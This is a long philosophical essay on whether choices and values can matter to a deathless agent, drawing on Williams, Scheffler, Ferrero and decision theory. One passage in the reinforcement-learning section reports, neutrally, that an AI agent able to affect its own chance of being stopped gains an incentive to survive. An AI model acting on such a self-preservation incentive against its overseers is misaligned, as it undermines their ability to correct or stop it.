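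The world also gains things worth caring about. If the mosses die out and Paul is dead, Ines may make new friends and find something else to study. She will end up with nothing only if she can't form attachments as fast as she loses them, and that again depends on her psychology. Behrendt's alienated woman, who withdraws to protect what she loves from a changing world, can't form new attachments that fast.

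### Very long lives and endless ones

Danaher explains in another essay for the IEET that Samuel Scheffler, like Greene, holds that Williams's argument is about very long lives, not deathlessness as such. Deathlessness adds the inability to end one's life once one's desires have run out.

Being unable to end one's life later makes a large difference to the decision to become deathless. Gorman considers a woman offered an elixir of immortality. If the woman refuses it, her life has some finite value, say 100. If she takes it, the value is positive infinity if she stays interested and negative infinity if she ends up permanently bored. The expected value of taking it is undefined because it adds the two infinities, however likely she thinks boredom is, so Gorman recommends great caution. But this applies only to an agent that cannot end its life. An ageless woman who could still die would not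 face the negative infinity, because she could end her life after a finite number of bad years. This assumes that she would really do so, and Čapek's Elina was still afraid to die even though she was tired of living.

Scheffler nevertheless thinks that Williams noticed something true of ordinary lives. People are most engaged when an activity absorbs them and they forget themselves. They also want to go on living as themselves, and a settled character limits what can absorb them. Scheffler concludes that a person's reasons to live are, in a sense, reasons not to live as herself. This seems to confuse not thinking about oneself with not living as oneself. A pianist absorbed in a sonata has stopped thinking about herself, but she is absorbed because of her own taste and training. Scheffler's own argument that people need death, in *Fear, Death, and Confidence*, is that without it they could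 not stay confident that their activities are valuable.

Anderson (2014), in *Death and Value Reignition*, tries to reconnect Williams's argument to death. He accepts that people who lived long enough would probably become bored, but thinks mortals could always recover, because the sense that time is running out can reignite desires that have burnt out. A being that cannot die lacks this sense. He therefore thinks people could live well for a hundred million years but not for ever.

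Even on this suggestion, someone with ninety million years left would be no better placed than an immortal for most of her life, because she would hardly feel that time was running out. The remedy also depends on expecting to die, so it would work just as well for someone who was deathless without knowing it. Time can also seem short for reasons other than one's own death, as it may for the deathless Ines, who still has only about ten years with Paul.

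### An agent that cares about others, and an agent that is never bored

Suppose Ines mainly wants to help people. If she cares only about Paul, her desire to look after him will last at most until he dies. If she cares about anyone who needs help, then, like Gorman's doer of good deeds, she will have something to do as long as people need help. Williams could answer that she may stop caring, and on his view of reasons she would then have no reason to help. But he gives no argument that her concern must run out before the need does, and while her concern lasts, her choices are significant.

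An agent that lives for open-ended enquiry is in a weaker position than one that lives to care for people who need help. The enquirer wants to continue only while its questions interest it, but a carer may find the people she looks after boring and can still want them to recover.

Some philosophers think that an agent that is never bored, which may seem the simplest counterexample to Williams, would have to be a limited creature. Geoffrey Scarre, quoted by Burley, says that beings able to withstand immortality would have to be either much duller than people, like a sheep or a rabbit, or so godlike in their patience that it too might be hard to tell from dullness. Christine Overall imagines a dog that could happily wake up for ever to the prospect of breakfast and a walk.

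Williams treats boredom as a kind of perception. An immortal dog that still wants its walk on the millionth morning has not failed to perceive a lack of things to care about, because it still cares about its walk. One may think its life is poor because it wants so little, but it is not mistaken about its situation.

An agent that carried on contentedly after it had run out of things to care about would resemble a person who cannot feel pain and leaves her hand on a hot stove. Such a person can still protect herself by looking at her hand. The agent might likewise judge that its work no longer served anything it wanted, and change course without feeling bored. It would lack a form of perception only if it had no way of telling that its work had stopped serving its aims. One could test this by giving it a task that served none of them and seeing whether it noticed.

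## Scarce time as the source of value

Scheffler (2013) argues in *Death and the Afterlife* that living for ever would undermine Ines's confidence in what she values, even if Williams is wrong about desire and she never runs out of things she wants to do. Much of the book is about how people depend on others who will live after them, but this argument concerns a person's own death. The problem Scheffler describes would begin on Ines's first deathless day, because it comes from how much time she has, whereas the one Williams describes would take centuries to appear.

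People have time for only a small part of what is worth doing, so they have to decide what comes first. Deciding makes them ask which things are worth caring about, and their values come from the answers. Someone with unlimited time would not have to put anything first, so Scheffler doubts that ideas of value would guide her much, if at all. The John Templeton Foundation's *The Legacy Paradox* compares this argument with Rawls's view that questions of justice arise only where goods are moderately scarce, since nobody would need rules for sharing goods if there were plenty of everything.

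Scheffler means a strict kind of immortality. Oskam and Buben (2026), in *Bergson, Heidegger, and the Temporality of Immortality*, point to a footnote in which he assumes that a person either dies or necessarily lives for ever, with no risk of death at any time. This supports Danaher's reading of him. Greene quotes another of Scheffler's remarks, that it is not trivial to assume immortals would still feel pleasure and pain. Unlike Ines, who still feels both, an immortal that felt neither would be close to invulnerable, and it would be much easier to believe that nothing mattered to it.

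### What the argument has to show

In *The Afterlife*, Scheffler (2012) understands valuing much as Mitchell-Yellin does, as a mixture of belief, emotion and readiness to act. If Ines values her friendship with Paul, she thinks it is good, worries when he is ill, thinks his illness is worth worrying about, and sees his need for help as a reason to go to him.

This account doesn't mention limited time, and the deathless Ines could meet every part of it. Scheffler therefore needs a further premise, that creatures come to have such attitudes only because their time is short. He says something like this in Marshall's interview *death afterlife justice and value*, where he traces much of the pressure to form values to people's awareness that they have so little time. Because this claim is about where values come from, it casts more doubt on whether a god who has always existed could have values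 than on whether Ines could, since she formed hers during fifty years as a mortal. In her case, Scheffler would also have to show that values fade once the pressure is gone.

Two claims are easy to confuse here. The strong claim is that people need death to value anything. Ferrero quotes Scheffler as saying that mortality is a condition of being guided by "any value at all". The weak claim is that death affects what people value, so immortals would value different things or value them differently. Scheffler is more cautious in the interview with Marshall than in the book, saying that we have little or no idea what, if anything, would matter to immortals. But if we have no idea what would matter to them, we can't say that nothing would.

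Danaher, in his essay for the IEET, accepts most of Scheffler's argument but draws a weaker conclusion. He thinks the wish to live for ever may be misconceived, because such a life could not preserve what people now value. But he allows that immortals might acquire new values to compensate. If so, someone who wants her present life to go on indefinitely would still lose what she values now, but a deathless agent's choices could matter to her by her new values.

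Danaher's version of the argument also concludes that an endless life might not be a human life. Oskam and Buben object that Scheffler begs the question by assuming that immortals are inhuman and then concluding that their lives lack human meaning. This dispute hardly matters to whether deathless agents can judge ethically, because a god's choices could matter to the god even if its life were nothing like ours.

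### Life stages

Scheffler gives three reasons for thinking that human values presuppose death. The first is that a life has stages. In his view a life needs a beginning, a middle and an end, and he compares a life without temporal limits to a circle without a circumference. Ines, who is deathless, cannot be middle-aged because her life has no middle. What counts as an achievement also depends on the stage a person has reached. In the IEET essay, Danaher gives the example of learning to read, which is an achievement for a child but not for most adults.

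Danaher finds this the least persuasive of the three reasons, since an endless life could still divide into stages of finite length. A child is proud of reading because it is new and hard for her, and she would be proud whether she was going to die at eighty or never. If Ines took up the violin in her fourth century, she would be a beginner again. She would lose only the stages defined by nearness to death, such as old age.

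Some philosophers think a life needs an end because it needs the kind of closure that stories have. Ferrero replies that few lives follow a single story from start to finish, and that closure need not bring anything to a stop. A piece of music can resolve a harmony and carry on, in principle forever. He thinks people try to make their lives cohere only over a limited stretch of time. Ines, for example, feels bound by what she promised Paul last year, but probably not by the ambitions she had at fifteen. This stretch moves forward as time passes, so an endless life could consist of overlapping stretches, each short enough for a person to manage.

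Oskam and Buben attack the idea of stages itself, drawing on the French philosopher Henri Bergson. Bergson distinguished measured time, which people picture as a line cut into intervals, from duration, which is time as someone lives through it. Duration flows without breaks. Puberty, for instance, is in preparation from birth, and nobody wakes up to find herself in a new stage of life. On this view, Scheffler's stages are snapshots of a continuous change. A person also never experiences her life as a completed whole, because she is dead once it is complete. Bergson did not discuss immortality in this connection, but Oskam and Buben infer that an immortal would experience time much as mortals do, as a present that grows out of the past and leads into an open future.

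This is a good answer to anyone who fears that an endless life would feel shapeless. It answers Scheffler less well, because his main concern is decisions. A woman of forty wondering whether to have a child may experience time as an unbroken flow, but she still has to consider how many years she has left to have one. Stages of life can also be real even if the change between them is gradual, just as people sensibly plan around day and night although no exact moment divides them.

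### Risk of loss

Scheffler's second reason is that ideas such as loss, illness, injury and danger get much of their meaning from our knowledge that people die, and that without these ideas, health, safety and benefit would mean little. Ferrero answers with three kinds of loss that do not depend on a finite life: pain, disappointment, and loss of standing, as when someone is betrayed or neglected. A toothache hurts tonight whatever happens in later centuries. If Paul betrays Ines and they reconcile a hundred years later, she has still been betrayed in the meantime. Ferrero accepts that the future can make such losses larger or smaller, but they would still be losses.

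Oskam and Buben go further and argue that being unable to die raises the stakes, because an immortal may have to regret her worst mistake for ever, whereas a mortal's regret ends when she dies. They suggest that the stakes may even be infinitely higher, which is too strong as a general claim because an immortal also has for ever to make amends or get over her mistake. But one lasting regret would be enough to give her a use for the idea of harm. Scheffler himself claims only that danger takes *much* of its content from death. The rest must come from elsewhere, so a deathless agent could still be in danger of being hurt, disappointed or abandoned.

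### Urgency

The third reason, and the most important for choice, is that time is short. Scheffler thinks immortals would face few decisions like our tragic or difficult ones. Greene quotes a similar thought from the philosopher Richard Wollheim, who expected that a deathless person would no longer choose between two things, only which to do first. She would do whichever suited the moment, so Wollheim says weather reports would become immensely important.

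Stephen Cave has suggested that an immortal who faced a rainy millennium could spend it in bed. Thomas (2018), in *Mortality and Meaningfulness*, replies that she could, but asks why she would want to. People often do things because they like them, with no deadline in mind. Someone who meets her friends at the pub tonight usually goes because she expects to enjoy the evening, not because one of them might die before they can meet again. Thomas adds that an immortal can waste time by spending it badly, even though she cannot run out of it, just as someone with infinite wealth can still spend money on rubbish. He quotes Frances Kamm, who thinks it would be peculiar if waste mattered to people with a little life left but not to people with an infinite amount.

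Thomas and Kamm show that an immortal could tell a good day from a bad one and prefer the good one. Scheffler could accept this and reply that preferring something does not amount to giving it priority. Priority matters when choosing one good thing means losing another. Thomas's example is a choice between reading a novel and poking oneself in the eye, and anyone who chooses the novel gives up nothing she wants.

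Oskam and Buben, drawing on Bergson, think time is scarce even for an immortal because it flows on and nobody can reverse it. This doesn't follow. Last Tuesday will never return, but an immortal who missed it has lost nothing if every later day offers the same things. Their better example is someone who wants to be the world's greatest hot-dog eater, which will be impossible once the contests end. He has a reason to hurry even if he will live forever, because the opportunity will close. Scheffler partly accepts this, since he admits in a footnote that immortality would not remove every kind of temporal scarcity. That admission weakens his argument that valuing things depends on being mortal.

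### Ferrero on scarce opportunities

Ferrero pictures an agent's possible futures as a garden of forking paths. Each choice takes her down one path and away from others. She may later reach some of what the other paths offered, but the rest is gone for good, and Ferrero calls this loss the permanent opportunity cost of her choice. A choice has this cost when she turns down an alternative that she can never get back to and that nothing still within her reach would match. If this holds for at least one alternative, her opportunities are structurally scarce.

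An agent's opportunities are scarce in this sense if taking one closes off another, regardless of how many she has or how good they are. A woman with a thousand excellent options can therefore be short of opportunities, while a prisoner who can only pace his cell or lie on his bunk, and can do either at any time for ever, is not, even though he is miserable.

The opposite condition is structural abundance, where choosing one option never prevents the agent from taking another, mistakes and delays do no lasting damage, and there is time to go through all the options in any order. The agent still has to plan some things, since she must put up the walls of a house before the roof, but she never has to hurry or worry about missing anything. Ferrero thinks that deliberation as people know it, along with risk, achievement and regret, would have almost no place in such a life.

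A mortal could live in structural abundance too. A man on an island might have ten pastimes that all stay open to him, and die only after he has enjoyed them in every order and as often as repeating them adds anything. His life is finite, but choosing one pastime never means giving up another. Finitude therefore does not entail scarcity, as Ferrero's own discussion of mortals in abundance shows, although he writes at one point that it does. Death forces people to give up some options for others only when it comes before they have finished with what is open to them. It usually does come that early, which may be why people easily credit death with an effect that any closing of opportunities would have.

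Ten years on, the nursing home rings the deathless Ines to say that Paul will probably not live until morning, and that he is frightened and asking for her. She is sorting specimens, which can wait a million years. If she goes, she gives up nothing that she cannot have later. If she stays at home, he dies alone, and none of the infinitely many nights that follow will give her another chance to comfort him. She may sit with other dying friends in later centuries, and that may be just as worthwhile, but it will do nothing for Paul.

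Scheffler could answer that this is an easy choice, because only one of the options involves any loss for her, and that he was speaking of difficult and tragic choices. Suppose that Ines's sister is also dying tonight, in a city three hundred miles away, and Ines can be with only one of them. The choice is as hard for her as it would be for a mortal, because more years at the end of life would not let either woman be in two places tonight.

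Both versions depend on other people's deaths, and Ferrero wants a stronger result. He holds that permanent loss does not require anybody to die, only that some opportunities do not come back. If Paul were deathless, he might still give his first concert tonight, and if Ines missed it, she could never hear it, however many more he gave. But this is a smaller loss than missing his death, and she could make up for most of it by going to his second. If everyone were deathless, there would still be some scarcity, though probably much less than there is now, unless people could lose one another for good in other ways.

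A defender of Scheffler might say that in infinite time every opportunity recurs. The immortals in a story by Jorge Luis Borges believe this, and several philosophers have adopted the idea. Ferrero objects that they assume it without argument. Over infinite time, events might go through every combination or repeat one cycle forever, but they might also keep moving in one direction, with new opportunities arising and old ones disappearing for good.

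Simple arithmetic supports him. Suppose the chance that an opportunity returns is one in four in the next century and halves every century after that. Over infinitely many centuries, these chances add up to one half, so it is at least as likely as not that the opportunity never returns. Even if some distant night reproduced this one exactly, with a man just like Paul in the same bed, comforting that man would not change how Paul died.

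Ferrero considers one reason to think agents must be capable of ending. Following Christine Korsgaard, he allows that a rational agent may have to keep holding herself together against forces that could break her up, and that she might fail irreparably. If so, no agent could be guaranteed to survive, but an agent could still go on forever, because she could always be in danger of failing without ever failing. He says he is defending only the conceivability of an endless life with scarce opportunities. He does not claim that our universe allows such a life, or that the good things in it would never run out.

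### Greene on very long lives

Ferrero looks for scarcity in the world, while Greene looks for it mainly in the agent. He asks the reader to imagine having lived for a very long time, without knowing how long. Your memories grow less detailed the further back they go, and beyond a certain point you remember nothing. You have fifty years left on your contract as a philosophy professor and do not know what you will do afterwards. You don't know whether you will ever die, but you are certain that you will eventually forget the people you now care about.

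Greene uses fading memory mainly to address the problem of boredom, but it also creates a deadline. If Ines will have forgotten her sister in three hundred years, she has only three hundred years to enjoy remembering her. The contract also creates a deadline, since the professor has as much reason as any mortal colleague to finish a book before the contract ends.

Greene replies to Wollheim that immortals might prefer good experiences sooner rather than later, as most people do. An immortal with this preference would have to consider how much she wanted each thing, because she could not have everything soon. Greene adds that if the immortal gave no weight to anything more than a thousand years away, she would decide within the same framework as a mortal who expected to live another thousand years.

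The comparison holds only at a single moment. A century later, the mortal has nine hundred years left, and her choices are becoming more constrained. The immortal still has a thousand years in view, because her horizon moves forward with her. The immortal has a reason to put some things first, but she never experiences running out of time. The same is true of Ferrero's moving stretches.

Another of Greene's cases avoids this problem. Suppose you live exactly the life you will in fact live, but at the point where you would have died you enter a machine that gives you endless pleasure. If what you do before entering the machine matters more than what you do inside it, you have the same reason to get things done before you enter as a mortal has before she dies. Greene thinks anyone who denies that this life has value must explain why pleasure afterwards would spoil the earlier years when death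 does not, and it is hard to see how they could. Scheffler might fairly reply, however, that entering the machine, like dying, ends the part of life in which a person chooses and acts. The case shows that something other than death can limit the active part of a life, but it leaves open whether that part needs a limit.

### The pressure to shape a life

This suggests Scheffler's best answer to his critics. He can agree that the deathless Ines has to choose between Paul and her sister tonight, and that she will always face such choices, but point out that she never has to decide what her life as a whole will be about. She can be a botanist for two centuries, then a musician, then bring up children. A mortal has time for only a few such things, and sooner or later has to choose which. Seana Shiffrin, whom Thomas quotes, thinks people have a reason to build their lives around certain values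 because those lives will not last. Someone without that reason might deal well with each emergency and still drift from one century to the next.

The answer fits what Scheffler has written since. Thomas Nagel, reviewing Scheffler's 2025 book *One Life to Lead* in the London Review of Books, describes leading a life as shaping it "as an extended whole", with its past and future in view. But the same book also offers grounds for a reply. Scheffler holds there that nobody can value everything, because to value something is to be emotionally invested in it. A person can be invested in only so much at once, and having more years does not raise that limit. If Ines devotes this century to mosses, her friends' grandchildren will grow up without knowing her. As Thomas points out, an immortal still has to decide which things to do at all, which to do now and how intensely to pursue them.

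Ferrero observes that in a world like ours each choice tends to make more of the rejected paths unreachable, and that these losses accumulate. After five hundred years of looking after people, Ines would have friends, skills and obligations that five hundred years of soldiering would not have given her. Some of the options she had rejected would no longer be available, and her life would have taken on a definite shape whether or not she had intended it to.

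Scheffler is still right that mortality gives decisions like Ines's a weight they would otherwise lack. When the mortal Ines spends ten years caring for Paul, she gives him a large share of her working life. No number of years is a share of an endless life, and the deathless Ines can always return to her mosses, so she gives up less by caring for him. Her choice is also weaker evidence of how she ranks Paul against her work.

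But a choice can be significant without the pressure to shape a whole life. Plenty of mortals never ask what their lives as a whole are about, and the small children in Kolodny's example could not ask it, yet they care intensely about what happens to them and to others. A woman who has drifted through life may still be desperate to reach the hospital before her friend dies, and she has good reason to be. The pressure to shape a life bears on how well someone leads it, but she can have reason to care what she does tonight without that pressure.

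Only the weak claim is therefore defensible, not the strong one. Without death, people would probably rank their pursuits less strictly and give up less for one another, and some of their present values might fade. Scheffler's argument is most convincing for an agent that has always been deathless, whose opportunities all return, and who cares about nothing that can perish. Such an agent would hardly ever have to choose one good thing over another, and might never have learned to. But if it could feel pain, it would still have an immediate reason to stop it.

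## How an agent with unlimited time should choose

Ferrero lists the basic motivation to do anything at all among the things that Scheffler thinks depend on a finite life. In the popular version of this thought, someone with endless time would never have a reason to act today, because tomorrow would always do as well. Decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes differ in value and likelihood, can settle whether endless time takes away an agent's reason to act on its preferences now. But the theory assumes that the agent already prefers some outcomes to others, so it can't settle whether a deathless agent would have preferences.

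### Opportunities that may close

Suppose Ines, who is deathless, hears of a rare moss that grows on a single cliff. Seeing it would be worth 100 units of value to her, but each year there is a 5% chance that a rockfall will destroy it. If she waits ten years, the chance that the moss will still be there is 0.95^10, or about 60%, so the expected value of the trip falls from 100 to about 60. She therefore has a reason to go now, even though she will live for ever.

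Other reasons can outweigh this one. If the trip became 6% more rewarding every year, perhaps because she was learning more about mosses, she would do better to wait, since a gain above about 5.3% a year makes up for the risk of losing the moss. And if Paul needed her this year, she would have to compare two opportunities that might both be gone later.

Mortality would add very little urgency. If Ines had a one in a thousand chance of dying each year, she would also multiply by 0.999 for each year of delay, which would lower the expected value after ten years from 59.9 to 59.3. Almost all the urgency comes from the cliff, which fits Ferrero's view that scarce opportunities matter more than a limited lifespan. If the moss were safe, only her own death could stop her from seeing it, and a ten-year delay would lower the expected value from 100 to about 99.

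### The wine that always improves

The worry about endless delay is justified in some cases. The philosopher John Pollock invented one in 1983, quoted in Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013). Fine wine eventually goes bad, but a bottle of EverBetter Wine keeps improving forever. Pollock asks when we should drink it.

Suppose the wine is worth 1 after one year, 2 after two years and so on, and that no harm can come to the bottle or to Ines. The wine would always be better a year later, so she always seems to have a reason to wait. If she always waits, she never drinks it, which is the worst outcome. *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* describes the general pattern, in which an infinite series of apparently sensible choices leads to a result far worse than the values along the way would suggest.

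A small risk can create a best time to drink the wine. If Ines had a one in a thousand chance of dying each year, a plan to drink the wine in year n would be worth n × 0.999^n, which is highest at about a thousand years. The same yearly chance of the bottle breaking would set the same date for the deathless Ines. But a risk of death doesn't always set a best date. If the wine improved by 1% a year, compounding, the improvement would outweigh a 0.1% yearly risk of death however long she had already waited. An ageless woman would then always seem to have a reason to wait another year, and if she always waited, she would die with the bottle unopened. Ordinary people avoid this problem because old age limits how long they can wait.

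The puzzle can arise without a long-lived agent. In *Infinity in ethics* (Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2001), Peter Vallentyne describes a version in which, at each time, someone can either produce some value and end the series or leave a larger amount for next time. One immortal could make all the choices, or a succession of mortals could. A family that handed the bottle down from parent to child could also put off drinking it for ever.

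One reply is that Ines should settle for a date that is good enough instead of looking for the best one. She could then drink the wine after, say, five hundred years. But Vallentyne points out that she could also wait at every point, since an even better bottle will be available next year. He thinks the solution is probably to judge whole strategies instead of single choices. Drinking the wine after five hundred years is a good enough strategy, but always waiting is not, because she would never drink the wine.

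A strategy helps only if Ines keeps to it. In *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003) imagine a man in purgatory who can earn two days in heaven by first spending a day in hell. Each evening, before he can collect his reward, God offers him the same deal again. He always accepts, and so spends eternity in hell. His mistake is to judge each offer without considering which later offers he will accept.

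The same question changes Ines's reasoning about the wine. Waiting is better than drinking now only if she will eventually drink the wine. If she expects to drink it in ten years, she should wait. But in ten years she will face the same choice, because the wine will still be improving. If she concludes that she will never drink it, she should drink it now, since a glass today is better than none. So she cannot settle on a date she can trust herself to keep, or on never drinking it.

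She could solve this by signing a contract, which she could not cancel, for a wine merchant to open the bottle and pour it for her in five hundred years. But no date would be the best one to write into the contract. Arntzenius and colleagues describe a similar case, in which God lets someone choose any finite lifespan and a longer one is always better. Two years is a better choice than one, and three is better than two, but the question of which lifespan to choose has no answer. If the benefit of extra years levelled off towards some maximum, that person could come close to it by picking a very large number. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, suggests that when no option is best, decision theory could permit any option above some very high threshold.

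Arntzenius and colleagues reach a harsher conclusion for agents who cannot bind themselves. Satan has cut an apple into infinitely many pieces, and God will expel Eve from the Garden if she takes infinitely many of them. Whatever she does about the other pieces, she is better off with any particular piece than without it. If she could bind herself, she could take the first million and stop. If she can't, and she is sure that taking one piece won't affect what she does about the rest, they hold that she is rationally required to take every piece. They blame her expulsion on her inability to bind herself, not on irrationality.

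Meacham rejects this defence. He argues that if a theory requires Eve to make choices she knows will end in disaster, that counts against the theory, even if only people who cannot bind themselves would suffer. He also notes that binding could mean having an extra option, like the contract with the wine merchant, or having the willpower to carry out a plan. Willpower alone wouldn't help someone who always followed standard decision theory, because she could not carry out a plan to refuse a piece that the theory required her to take.

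Whoever is right, the puzzle arises only for agents who care about the outcome. If Ines didn't care about wine, she would have no trouble deciding when to drink it. Few things that people care about keep improving forever while they wait, and Paul's illness is not one of them.

### Adding up an endless life

Another argument for indifference is that an endless life already has infinite value. This follows if each of Ines's years is worth at least some fixed amount, however small. Infinity plus one is still infinity, so one more good day seems to add nothing, and it seems not to matter whether she has it.

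Ord (2025), in *Evaluating the Infinite*, traces this kind of problem to the ordinary way of adding. An endless life worth 1 every year and an endless life worth 2 every year both have an infinite total, so comparing totals makes them equal, although the second is better at every moment. He compares this to a camera sensor so overloaded by a bright scene that the whole picture comes out white.

Using the long-run average value of a year instead would distinguish those two lives, but no finite improvement would change the average. A life worth 2 in its first year and 1 in every later year has the same average as a life worth 1 throughout. If Ines cared only about this average, she could leave Paul in the nursing home for ten years without making her life worse by her own standard. An immortal could become indifferent in this way, but only if she cared about the average instead of Paul.

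Economists have a better method, the overtaking criterion, which compares running totals. One life is better than another if, from some time onwards, its running total stays ahead. Formally, a stream of values x is better than a stream y if there is some time T such that x₁ + … + x_t > y₁ + … + y_t for every t > T. *The Cesàro average criterion on infinite utility streams and its extensions* (2025) traces a close variant, which requires only that the running total be at least as large, to two papers from 1965.

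An endless life with 2, 1, 1, 1… units of good in successive periods is better than one with 1, 1, 1, 1…, even though both totals are infinite. The extra unit makes it better because it keeps the running total always one ahead, at 2, 3, 4, 5… compared with 1, 2, 3, 4….

The criterion also gives Ines a reason not to delay when she won't lose the option by waiting. Suppose that learning Italian would add 1 to the value of every year afterwards, because she loves Dante, and that she could learn it in any century. If she starts ten years late, her total will stay 10 lower than if she had started on time.

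The overtaking criterion cannot rank two streams whose running totals keep trading the lead. For example, the stream 1, 0, 2, 0, 2, 0… has running totals of 1, 1, 3, 3, 5, 5…, while the stream 0, 2, 0, 2, 0, 2… has running totals of 0, 2, 2, 4, 4, 6…. Each stream is ahead every other year, so neither overtakes the other permanently.

The overtaking criterion is also sensitive to order. Vallentyne compares 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0… with 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0…. The first stays one ahead from the second year on, so the criterion ranks it higher. Yet both streams contain infinitely many ones and infinitely many zeros, so each is a rearrangement of the other. *Maximal Social Welfare Relations on Infinite Populations Satisfying Permutation Invariance* (2024) explains that overtaking is inconsistent with the principle that rearranging values makes no difference. This is a serious difficulty for comparing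 infinite populations, because people don't come in any natural order, but it is less serious for a single life, because years have a natural order.

Finally, the criterion ranks lives without measuring how much better one is than another, so it is little help with gambles. Ord uses the hyperreals, a number system that extends the ordinary numbers to include many different infinite ones. The stream 1, 1, 1… has the infinite value ω, and 2, 1, 1… has the value ω + 1. Gorman's woman is offered an elixir of immortality, which had no expected value under ordinary addition but would have one in this system. If her endless life would be worth 1 a year if she stayed interested and −1 a year if she became permanently bored, and the chance of staying interested is 60%, the elixir is worth 0.6ω − 0.4ω, or 0.2ω. This is infinitely more than the 100 she would get by refusing it. She might still sensibly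 refuse because of the 40% chance of endless misery, so the expected value does not settle whether she should take the elixir.

Infinite totals are a problem for mortals too. Ord points out that they arise for anyone who is not absolutely certain that the future is finite. A mortal who thinks there is a one in a million chance of an endless, happy afterlife already has an infinite expected total, whether or not she visits her friend tonight. If infinite totals made choices insignificant, many people's choices would already be insignificant.

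### Whether anything possible must eventually happen

So far we have assumed that Ines is deathless. Thomson (2024), in *Why It Is Better for a Dasein Not to Live Forever*, doubts that the technologies people hope for could make anyone deathless. (Dasein is Heidegger's word for the kind of being that people are.) Thomson argues that any event that remains possible, however unlikely, is certain to happen given infinite time, so a woman who never aged would eventually have a fatal accident.

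The argument works if the hazard, h, is the same in every period. The chance of surviving n periods is then (1 − h)^n. However small h is, this tends to zero as n grows, so the chance of living for ever is zero. The medically immortal woman with a hazard of one in a thousand a year, who had an even chance of surviving about 693 years, has only about a one in 22,000 chance of surviving ten thousand.

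But an agent's risk of ending can fall over time. Suppose an agent keeps making itself safer, so that its risk halves every century, from 10% in the first to 5% in the second, 2.5% in the third and so on. Although the agent could end in any century, as Thomson's premise requires, its chance of never ending is 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 × 0.9875…, which converges to about 81%.

The agent has a chance of never ending because its risks fall so fast that they add up to a finite total, in this case 20%. If the risk had fallen more slowly, from 10% in the first century to half of that in the second, a third in the third, a quarter in the fourth and so on, the total would have grown without limit and the agent would have been certain to end eventually. Even so, it would have had almost a one in four chance of surviving for a million centuries.

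Thomson therefore also needs the premise that nobody could keep reducing the risk fast enough. That may well be true of any technology people could build, since halving a risk every century forever would be very hard. If so, people who hope technology will make them immortal can expect at most to become ageless, and they would keep any reasons to act that come from being mortal.

The same arithmetic applies to everything else that can happen to a deathless agent. If Ines always had at least a one in a thousand chance each year of betraying a friend, she would be certain to do it eventually, and then to do it again. To have any chance of never doing it, she would have to keep becoming more trustworthy for ever, at a fast enough rate. If she cares about her friends, she therefore has a reason to start improving early.

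### Discounting as mortality

In reinforcement learning, a branch of AI, a program learns by trial and error to collect numerical rewards. It often gives less weight to later rewards by multiplying each one by the discount factor γ, a number between zero and one, once for every step of delay. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines the quantity to maximize as R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …, where R₁ is the next reward, R₂ the one after that, and so on. When γ is close to zero, little beyond the next reward counts, and later rewards count for much more as γ approaches one.

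A second program doesn't discount at all but may stop after any step. It is certain to get the next reward, and after each step it has a chance γ of continuing. Its chance of reaching the second reward is γ, the third γ², and so on, so its expected total is R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …. The discounting program maximizes the same sum, so the same course of action is best for both. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021) credits this result to a 1994 book by Puterman.

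A deathless agent with a discount factor of 0.95 should make the same choices as a mortal agent that doesn't discount future rewards but has a 5% chance of ending at each step. For both, a reward of 100 that is ten steps away is worth about 60 now. A deathless agent can therefore have urgency, if urgency means preferring good things sooner.

Discounting also keeps the total finite, as long as there is a limit to how large each reward can be, and Ord reports that this is one of the standard reasons economists give for it. But it has a serious drawback for an agent that will live for ever. At a discount factor of 0.95 a year, ten years of loneliness for Paul starting a century from now would count for less than a hundredth of what they would if they started today.

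The equivalence fails if the agent can affect its own chance of surviving, as mortals usually can. *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator* (2022) models an agent whose chance of being stopped depends on the costs accumulated from its earlier actions, so its discount factor changes with what it does. Adding the same bonus to every reward doesn't change the choices of a deathless agent that is merely impatient, with a fixed discount factor, because it gets the bonus whatever it does. But an agent that can make itself last longer collects more bonuses by surviving, which gives it a new reason to be careful. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives this survival incentive mathematically.

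An agent may also be unsure of its own hazard. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) shows that if the hazard is constant but unknown, the expected chance of surviving can fall steeply at first and then much more slowly. This happens because an agent that has already lasted a long time has evidence that its hazard is low. Suppose Ines is deathless but doesn't know it, and starts with a rough guess that her risk of dying is 5% a year. In one simple model of her uncertainty, after 980 years she would put the risk at about one in a thousand a year. A mistaken belief that she would die soon could make her hurry at first, but not for ever if she learned from experience.

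All these calculations take the rewards as given. Multiplying every reward by a million would change no choice, so a woman who is desperate to see the moss and one who is mildly curious would get the same result, provided that they value everything else in the same proportions. The calculations also don't explain where values come from, which is Scheffler's question. Even when the numbers favor hurrying, an agent has a reason to hurry only if it has a reason to care about what they measure.

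Treating discounting as mortality also assumes that nothing counts after the agent ends, because a terminal state brings no further reward. That makes sense for pleasures like wine, which Ines has to be alive to enjoy, but much less sense for her concern for Paul. If the mortal Ines thought she might die tonight, she would expect to give him less help, but she would still want somebody to look after him tomorrow.

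## Experiments on how limited time changes what people value

Psychologists have tested whether having less time changes what people care about, either by comparing people with little time left and people with more, or by asking people to imagine being in one of those situations.

The best-known theory is socioemotional selectivity theory, developed by the Stanford psychologist Laura Carstensen. *Taking time seriously* (1999) sets out the theory, which divides people's social goals into gaining knowledge and managing emotions. People who think they have plenty of time put knowledge first, while people who think their time is short put emotional goals first. Suppose Ines has a free afternoon and could spend it with a visiting expert on mosses or with an old friend. The theory predicts that she is more likely to choose the expert at twenty-five and the friend at eighty. Her age matters only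 because people usually expect to have less time left as they get older.

### Imagined futures and real endings

Fung, Carstensen and Lutz (1999), in *Influence of time on social preferences*, compared older and younger people in the United States and Hong Kong. In both places, the older people preferred familiar company and the younger people did not. The older people's preference disappeared when the researchers asked them to imagine an expansive future, so age alone cannot explain the preference.

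*Time perspective and social preference in older and younger adults* (2016) reports two experiments, one with 101 younger adults and one with 42 younger and 39 older adults. The researchers varied how much time people felt they had and measured whether they preferred emotionally close social partners or knowledgeable ones. Limited time strengthened the preference for close partners in both age groups, but only among people who were not tired from exercising self-control. In the second experiment, tired younger adults preferred close partners whether their time seemed short or long.

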